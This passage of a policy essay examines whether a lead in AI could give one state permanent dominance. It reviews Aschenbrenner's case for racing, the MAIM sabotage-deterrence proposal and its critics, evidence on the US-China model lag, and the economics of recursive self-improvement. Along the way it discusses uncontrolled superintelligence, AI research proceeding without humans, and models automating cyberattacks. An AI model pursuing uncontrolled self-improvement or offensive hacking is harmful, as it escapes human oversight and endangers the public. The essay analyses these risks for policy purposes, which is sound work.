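Even so, the slogan affects policy. Trump tends to use it when someone proposes to slow AI down or regulate it. He said "whoever wins AI wins" when asked about doing so, and at the United Nations he used the slogan while rejecting international control. In the July interview he accepted the need for some guardrails but wanted "to do as little as possible". If coming second means losing, any delay looks too dangerous, so nobody arguing against delay has to say how many months ahead the United States is or what advantage those months give it.

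## The argument in Situational Awareness and Superintelligence Strategy

Two texts try to explain how an AGI lead would produce a decisive and permanent advantage, which official statements leave out. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. All four think that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate the rest. Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States must gain that control first, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that rivals will sabotage any state that seeks it.

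### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. He thinks they could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade if they worked on weapons. At that pace, the lead of one to three years that he calls decisive would put the leader's technology 10 to 30 years ahead, or somewhat more. He credits the American victory in the Gulf War to a technological gap of 20 to 30 years. By that comparison, a lead of two or three years would be enough, but one year would fall short unless progress were even faster.

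He also finds it "plausible" that a lead of mere months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. This argument relies on a jump in the quality of the AI, because three months of research at ten times the normal pace would yield only two and a half years of progress. A few months might separate systems at roughly the human level from systems far above it, and the first superintelligences might be enough to give a decisive advantage before anyone had deployed them widely. They could hack an enemy's armed forces into paralysis, direct small drone swarms against its leaders, or design bioweapons. This version therefore depends almost entirely on premise 2.

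Aschenbrenner hedges more in his text than in his headings. He states in one heading that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, but writes below it that this "seems likely". He first says that a lead of one to three years "could" be decisive, then a few paragraphs later that a couple of years "would mean complete dominance". He calls economic growth of tens of percent a year plausible, and concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down. He does not hedge his recommendation that "the United States must win". Acting firmly on an uncertain forecast can make sense when losing would be terrible, but that depends on how likely the terrible outcome is and how much danger racing adds, and he gives no probability for either in the chapter.

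He doesn't take premise 1 for granted. By default he expects American companies to stay ahead through better algorithms, an advantage that might soon equal having 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. But he thinks China could outbuild the United States and steal what it lacks. He estimated in 2024 that Huawei's AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which he thought Beijing could afford. He also estimated that in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thinks someone could pass on the key algorithmic ideas in an hour-long call. Worse, a spy might steal the weights of an automated AI researcher, the numbers that make up the trained model. China could then start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, overtake the United States. So his most urgent demand is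 tighter security at American AI companies.

Aschenbrenner's argument for permanence is mostly about dictators. Past dictators had to rely on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a coup. A robotic army and police force programmed to obey one person would remove that check, while AI surveillance and near-perfect lie detection identified dissenters. This explains how a ruler could stay in power at home, but Aschenbrenner says much less about how one state could hold down others permanently. He admits that anyone holding such power would feel a "terrible temptation" to impose a grand plan on humanity, and hopes that American constitutional tradition would prevail over it. But an obedient robot army would remove the same check on a president, so Aschenbrenner needs a reason to think the tradition would still hold.

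Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty because breaking it would be too easy and too rewarding. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a crash programme by either side would not have overturned the balance. A state that cheated on a superintelligence treaty might win everything with a few months' head start. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, partly for safety. Unlike a two-month lead, this would let it pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe. Once American victory was certain, the United States would offer China noninterference in Chinese affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for nonproliferation and safety rules.

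China would have to trust a promise from a state that had become strong enough to break it, and would have good reason to act before the offer came. Aschenbrenner writes that rivals will have a strong incentive to disable each other's superintelligence clusters before anyone gains a permanent lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their strategy on this incentive, which Aschenbrenner treats as one more danger of the race.

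### Why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the prize a "strategic monopoly", meaning the unmatched power of a state that alone possesses superintelligence, which is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The paper considers the most likely route to be an "intelligence recursion", or recursive self-improvement with no human involvement. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the ability to keep inventing and fielding weapons faster than anyone else matters more than any particular "superweapon". They think this ability might also undermine nuclear deterrence.

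*Superintelligence Strategy* differs from Aschenbrenner on what other states would do while one state is building superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes the reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can undermine its rivals' security, or loses control of it and endangers every state, including itself. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they have a reason to stop the project even if they don't know which outcome to expect. The argument therefore does not depend on premise 7 being true.

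Superintelligence Strategy calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to disable an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A rival could begin by covertly tampering with training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They argue that states could do much of this already. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

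*Superintelligence Strategy* claims both that a crude form of MAIM is already the default and that governments should deliberately build a better one, as Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. To improve it, the paper proposes clear steps of escalation, inspections, and data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. It rejects a national crash programme, which the U.S.-China Commission had recommended four months earlier, because a state could not hide it and others would respond with force. It also expresses doubt that states could hold to a moratorium without reliable verification. But it does call for the United States to compete, by manufacturing more AI chips at home and using AI in its economy and armed forces.

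MAIM requires only that rivals believe in the advantage. A Chinese leader who wrongly thought an American project was about to produce a strategic monopoly would have the same reason to sabotage it as one who was right. The belief need not be strong. Suppose a government puts the chance of a monopoly at *p*, would suffer a loss *L* under it, and expects sabotage to remove a share *s* of the risk but bring a loss *C*, including from retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile whenever *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 50 times *C* and sabotage removes half the risk, the government should act whenever it puts the chance above 4 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a government might attack a project it expects to fail.

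Deterrence also requires the builder to expect the attack. According to Mowshowitz, each side must be confident that another major power takes superintelligence seriously and will act, and that its action will either succeed or lead to total war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that MAIM depends on beliefs shared by the main powers. The Chinese strategies published so far contain no such belief, so there is little public sign that MAIM is already operating. Mowshowitz suspects that leaders might not notice what was happening, or might notice but refuse to risk a war over something so uncertain. He cites North Korea, which correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons.

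### Whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone

A state has to know how far along its rival is before it can decide to attack. Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, as Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Progress toward superintelligence is much harder to see. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold in time. Jason Ross Arnold gives the fullest account of the problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. They might also watch the chips and miss a better algorithm, much as the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with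 a cheaply trained model in January 2025. Spying adds to the danger, because an agent placed to monitor a rival's progress can also steal the rival's work. And if each side fears that the other will attack on a false alarm, each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to notice. The first reply is fair about where the blame lies, but it doesn't make the rival's progress any easier to see, and MAIM depends on seeing it.

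The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which takes the danger of superintelligence very seriously, made the most systematic critique. *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern red lines. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks this is about the last point at which anyone could react, since a developer might almost immediately use the same systems to build a decisive cyberweapon. An earlier line is hard to place, because general progress in programming also makes AI better at AI research, and developers can greatly improve a model after training. The proposal is also circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to get inspectors access, but a state can't tell when to carry out the threat without inspectors.

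Hendrycks and Khoja defend vaguer limits by noting that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Small early attacks could also show a rival where the limit lies. This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but it works less well when progress is gradual. A rival can always say that today's system is only slightly better than yesterday's, and a small attack meant to clarify the limit may be a response to a misreading.

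Even well-aimed sabotage may only delay a project. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. MIRI's author had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage stopped AI development, but called the sample limited.

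Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, found a flaw in the incentives. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its project. If it carries on and is sabotaged, it loses the project and whatever more it has spent, but if the sabotage fails, it wins. Carrying on therefore looks like the better choice unless the attackers threaten something worse than the loss of the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. Such a state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less alarming methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate, after which others could consider "sober next steps". They don't say what those steps are. If they include war or the threat of it, then MAIM depends on punishment, which is what MIRI predicted and considers far more dangerous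 than sabotage alone.

A further difficulty, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), is that security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. The paper also notes that past sabotage has typically taken place in wartime, so attacking data centres in peacetime would be a drastic step. Mowshowitz thinks launching missiles at many data centres would probably start a full-scale war.

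Rehman and colleagues object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that a threatened state may defend itself. *Against racing to AGI* finds that both an open race and deterrence raise the risk of escalation. Some critics therefore propose changes to the strategy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller want to deter conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt, whereas MAIM relies on the industry remaining vulnerable. MIRI would set the red line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor more easily, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

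### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a milder version of Aschenbrenner's plan in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the lead to gain military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until the remaining adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies enjoyed at the end of the Cold War.

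Amodei relies on attraction as well as force, which makes premise 6 easier to satisfy, because most members would have something to lose if the order collapsed. His argument still requires the lead to become lasting superiority. Elsewhere, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, he argues that AI can help make smarter AI, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He does not explain how the coalition would deal with an adversary that rejected the offer and kept its nuclear weapons. A coalition also does not avoid the problem of sabotage, since Beijing might find a bloc of democracies with a monopoly on powerful AI just as threatening as the United States alone.

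### The premises and the evidence for them

| Premise | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A state gets and stays ahead | Possible for the US if it stops theft | Rivals will try to prevent it |
| 2. AI research widens the lead | Yes, perhaps within months | Plausible, through an intelligence recursion |
| 3. Conventional and cyber supremacy | Yes, with a lead of one to three years | Plausible, through new weapons |
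| 4. Defeat of nuclear retaliation | "Seems likely" | Possible |
| 5. Overwhelming economic size | Plausible within a decade | Possible, as AI replaces labour |
| 6. Use and permanence | A dictator could lock in his rule; the US should offer a deal | Rivals can't trust the holder's restraint |
| 7. Control of the AI | Achievable with enough time | Uncertain, and rivals are in danger either way |

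Aschenbrenner supports premises 3 and 4 with analogies and scenarios. Past wars are good evidence that a large gap in weapons can decide a conventional conflict, but they can't show that AI would open such a gap. To argue that it would, he extrapolates from the recent pace of AI progress to automated research, and from there to weapons that nobody has built. Each step moves further from what has been measured. His scenarios, such as mouse-sized drones sabotaging nuclear forces, illustrate his claim but don't show that such attacks would work.

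Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also reason by analogy, though Hendrycks and Khoja now describe the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid and rest the case on incentives. Some of the evidence in Superintelligence Strategy can be checked, such as how exposed data centres are and how easily a state could interrupt the supply of chips. The evidence for a monopoly consists of scenarios and the expectations of AI executives, who have a commercial interest in seeming close to a breakthrough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that no state can base its security on the hope that these executives are wrong. That is a sound reason for governments to prepare, but it doesn't make a monopoly more likely.

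Some critics say that this kind of writing helps create the race it describes. They cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers had dealt with threats to all of humanity and argued in 2023 that they tended to fail when each treated the threat as a matter of its own national security. These critics say that Aschenbrenner makes joint restraint look like surrender by presenting China as the danger, and that this invites Beijing to reason the same way. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to argue that the race defeats its own purpose because it raises the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. Aschenbrenner would answer that soaring AI revenues and visible advances will alert Beijing whatever anyone writes. The U.S.-China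 Commission called for an AGI programme five months after his essay appeared, but the timing doesn't prove he influenced it. The criticism also applies to *Superintelligence Strategy*, because MAIM cannot deter anyone until governments believe a monopoly is possible, and that belief may lead a government to race.

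## How large AI leads are and how fast rivals catch up

The first premise of the argument is that one state gets ahead in AI and stays ahead. The United States has been ahead since at least 2023, but usually by less than a year. Aschenbrenner's main case requires a lead of one to three years, so the length of the present lead matters, as does whether anything could extend it.

### How to measure a lead

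Analysts usually measure an AI lead by how long ago the leader reached the level the follower has just matched. If a Chinese model released in June scores the same as the best American model of the previous December, China is six months behind. More precisely, the lag is the time since the leader's best score was last at or below the follower's current best.

Comparing the release dates of a leading model and the rival model that matches it gives the follower's lag at its shortest, because the lag then grows every day until the follower releases something better. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models using an index of benchmark results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model then one day old, matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best American model already scored nine points higher.

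Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the lag between open-weight and closed models on every day and averages the results. It compares models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and counts a match if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples, so a model that is probably a little worse can still count as having caught up. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag in 2026 rises to six months. The gap in scores in 2026 averaged 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that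 rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

When comparing American and Chinese models, Epoch AI counts scores within one point of each other as equal. By that rule, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The 14-month gap came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. The data end around December 2025. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the seven-month average and the three-month average for open-weight models partly describe the same models. Much of the difference between the two averages probably comes from the matching rule, and some from Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight but American.

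How long a lead lasts also depends on whether a firm or a country holds it. The top place on the Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median holder kept it for about seven weeks. But every holder was American, so the United States has led for years without ever being very far ahead.

### The lag in 2026

A developer can make its lag look much shorter by choosing which benchmarks to report. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list in advance, and two of the benchmarks were not public, which makes it harder for developers to train for them.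 V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. On the non-public PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. By CAISI's estimates, the eight-month lag meant that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

The lag also varies by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model, released in June, level with an American model from six months earlier overall, but with one from only four months earlier in cyber. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure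 comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the seven-month figure from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. On the best-documented of these networks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the range suggests, scoring below a second-tier Anthropic model that was already seven months old.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, produced the widest disagreement. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it "all but erased" the American lead, because it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of building web pages and other user interfaces. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published. A week after the release,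 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reported much weaker results in hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's software, it never ran its own code on the target, while the top models did so in 20 cases on average. K3 may have been near the frontier in web design and far behind it in hacking, and the hacking tests are more relevant to the national-security claim.

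The most recent figures also conflict. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models trailed by 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. But when the best models all score above 80 on a test, a couple of points can represent many months of work. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a wider gap on Artificial Analysis's index, where the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65.

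| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 with a stricter match |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects, June 2026 | 6 |
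| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, late 2026 | Up to 9 (a projection) |

The differences between these methods are as large as any trend over time, so the table can't show whether the lag is growing. It suggests a lag of about four to nine months, with the higher figures more common on tests that developers can't prepare for.

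### How followers catch up

The easiest way for rivals to catch up is to read published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Even an announcement without technical details helps, because rivals learn from it that an approach works. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper on its method. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 did not fully catch up, but an open model had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. American firms could also learn from DeepSeek's paper.

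A follower can also train its model on a rival's outputs, which developers call distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own to produce similar answers, which costs much less than working out how to get them by trial and error. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the catch-up distillation explains. Its usefulness is limited, because a follower that mainly imitates its rival's answers has little left to learn from them once it draws level.

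Researchers who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which expensive experiments failed. Tencent, for example, made the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Aschenbrenner worries that someone could pass on key ideas in an hour-long call, and that worry applies to anyone who changes jobs. China also depends less and less on a few people with foreign experience. When CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the frontier of open-weight models.

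Stealing a model's weights could eliminate a rival's lag overnight, though the stolen weights would start to go out of date as soon as the leader trained a better model. Kimi K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, which at one byte each would fit on a portable hard drive. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week they were circulating online. Nobody has publicly shown that a government has stolen a frontier model's weights, although a successful thief would try to conceal the theft. In the best-known espionage case, an American jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers, which would help a follower build its own systems.

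Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same score with less computation, which helps a follower even if nothing leaks. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 in 2023. Moonshot used a little over a quarter as many for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, which scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 on the Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5 also comes within two points of GPT-5, then five months old, on roughly an eleventh of the computation. However, Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the comparison doesn't account for any computation that Moonshot saved by distillation. According to Epoch AI, models that run on consumer graphics cards have matched the frontier within a year.

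Cheaper training lets a follower reach the leader's old position sooner, but the leader can use the same improvements with more chips. Cheaper training therefore does more to spread a given capability than to close the gap at the top. This spread still matters for the claim, because an advantage that depends on being the only one with a particular capability, such as automated hacking, may last less than a year.

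### What could hold a follower back

American export controls on advanced AI chips began in October 2022, before Epoch's comparison of the two countries starts, so the comparison has no data from before the controls. The lag shrank from its 14-month peak while the controls were in force, so they didn't stop China from partly catching up, but the lag might have been shorter without them. Bloomberg Intelligence sees the recent Chinese gains as a reason to doubt the controls, The Straits Times reports. But DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

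Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies have rented computing power in other Asian countries. The Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai has had to postpone releases and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. If the controls failed partly because of this loophole, stricter enforcement could do more than past evidence suggests. Trump's decision to allow sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, however, loosens the controls.

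Chinese chips are not yet a good substitute for Nvidia's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 35 to 50 quadrillion depending on the workload, according to Tom's Hardware. Rubin also moves data to and from memory about five times as fast. China could compensate by building many more chips, if its factories could produce enough. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, which will take work but would make it less vulnerable to American export controls.

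Energy is a bigger problem for the United States than for China, which has been adding generating capacity much faster. Running large numbers of inefficient chips takes a lot of electricity, but if Huawei can make enough of them, China can probably power them. American companies can buy the best chips but may have to wait for power stations and grid connections.

Secrecy mainly stops rivals from learning through publication and distillation. American companies increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a rival model, and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. The projection in Tom's Hardware of a nine-month lag assumes that these defences and the tighter chip rules both work. That is plausible, but the forecast was made within weeks of the changes.

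### The same model on fewer chips

Even when one country's best models are only a short time behind another's, the two can differ greatly in how much AI they can use. The number of copies of a model that a country can run at once is roughly its computing power divided by what one copy needs. A follower that steals or downloads the leader's model catches up in models but gains no chips. A 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 percent of the computing power it could trace was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. If both countries had identical models and set aside the same share of chips to run them, the United States could run about five copies for every Chinese one. This ratio is a rough guide because the survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips and some owners hide theirs.

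The follower can narrow this gap with models that need less computation. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 are about equally capable in cyber, but on tasks that both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Prices are an imperfect measure of computation, because Chinese companies are in a price war and sell at low margins. But if the difference in computation were as large as the difference in price, a fivefold gap in chips would mean only a twofold gap in completed tasks.

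The number of copies of an AI that a country can run matters more for some uses than for others. An attacker may need only one success, and Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Any state could afford a few thousand dollars of computing. Automating a large part of an economy or a research programme, however, takes millions of copies running all the time, so a follower with equally good AI but fewer chips could still fall far behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. The shortage of chips may therefore soon limit China's use of AI more than the quality of its models does.

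### Whether a secret lead would last longer

All of these measurements come from a period when companies sold their best models to almost anyone and published some of their methods. A government that expected a decisive advantage could keep its best system secret, vet the staff and guard the weights. Rivals would then have no outputs to train on and might not know what to imitate. This is a good reason not to assume that the lag will stay at four to nine months, and Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down American laboratories depends on the same reasoning.

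Some evidence from 2026 suggests that comparing only publicly available models can understate a lead. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and at first gave only selected organisations access. In CAISI's test on the Chrome flaws, it scored 57 percent, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public, and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. A comparison of the models on sale would therefore have understated the American lead in this skill. UK AISI warns that its estimate of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Indexes can also omit unreleased systems. For example, Epoch AI's data include a Google DeepMind mathematics system, listed as unreleased, that has no score on the Capabilities Index.

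OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. In CAISI's tests, it did worse than Mythos Preview on the Chrome flaws, but it scored 78 percent on PortBench to Mythos Preview's 80, and 71 percent on a set of hacking puzzles to Mythos Preview's 66. OpenAI had been working on similar problems with similar resources, so restricting access to Mythos Preview could not keep it far behind. Chinese companies have fewer chips and may take much longer to reach this level by themselves.

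A secret programme would also give up some of what has kept the United States ahead. Sales help pay for chips, and having several competing firms makes the country less likely to lose its lead through one wrong technical bet. A single government project would have neither advantage unless the state paid for them. Secrecy also gives little protection against spies, since Soviet agents worked even inside the Manhattan Project.

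China could hide its best systems too. Its public models would then no longer show how far behind it was, and Washington might overestimate its own lead. Tighter rules on chip rentals and new defences against distillation will partly test the secrecy argument during 2027. If China's lag on non-public benchmarks grows well beyond nine months, restrictions can lengthen a lead more than the record so far suggests. If the lag stays at six or seven months, Chinese developers probably depended less on American models and chips than Washington believes.

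## Whether AI that improves AI would widen a lead

A lag of six or seven months is short if AI keeps improving at its present pace. According to Premise 2, recursive self-improvement could turn the same lag into a gap equal to years of progress. The mathematician I. J. Good described such self-improvement in 1965 (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

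"Unquestionably" was too strong, because automated research may still slow down if good ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out. An intelligence explosion also would not by itself favour one state. Premise 2 holds only if AI research speeds itself up and the speed-up reaches the follower late, weakly or not at all.

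### The research equation

Economists use one equation to model research in many industries. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI software, meaning algorithms, data and code, and leave out any limits from chips:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the software, roughly how much AI work each chip can do. *E* is research effort, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast the software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice the effort yields twice the progress, and a lower value means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder once the easy ideas are gone. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *E*^λ / *A*^β, which rises with effort and falls as software improves.

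While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more or better researchers on the same chips, so Chan and colleagues make *E* proportional to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The return to research effort is the ratio *r* = λ/β. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds more than enough research capacity to offset the growing difficulty, and growth accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate. If *r* is below 1, the added capacity doesn't fully offset the difficulty, and growth slows even though AI does all the research.

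Suppose software quality initially doubles in 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so the first three take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. After about 17 months, software is improving ten times as fast as at the start. If instead λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, and the pace has halved after five doublings.

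In the first case, the ever-shorter doublings add up to only 19 months, so under the equation the software would become infinitely good two months after reaching the tenfold pace. Chan and colleagues note that this is impossible because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. At some point *r* has to drop below 1, and nobody knows how much software can improve before then.

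Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run an automated workforce equivalent to about 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. This assumes that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a human researcher one working day.

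### Estimates of the return to research

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but their 90 percent intervals are wide. Two of the three extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. They measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published in each area. Their data also come from a period when developers were using many more chips each year, so the estimates may credit software with gains that needed extra hardware. If so, *r* would be lower in an explosion driven by software alone. But it could also be higher, since most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and one brilliant AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

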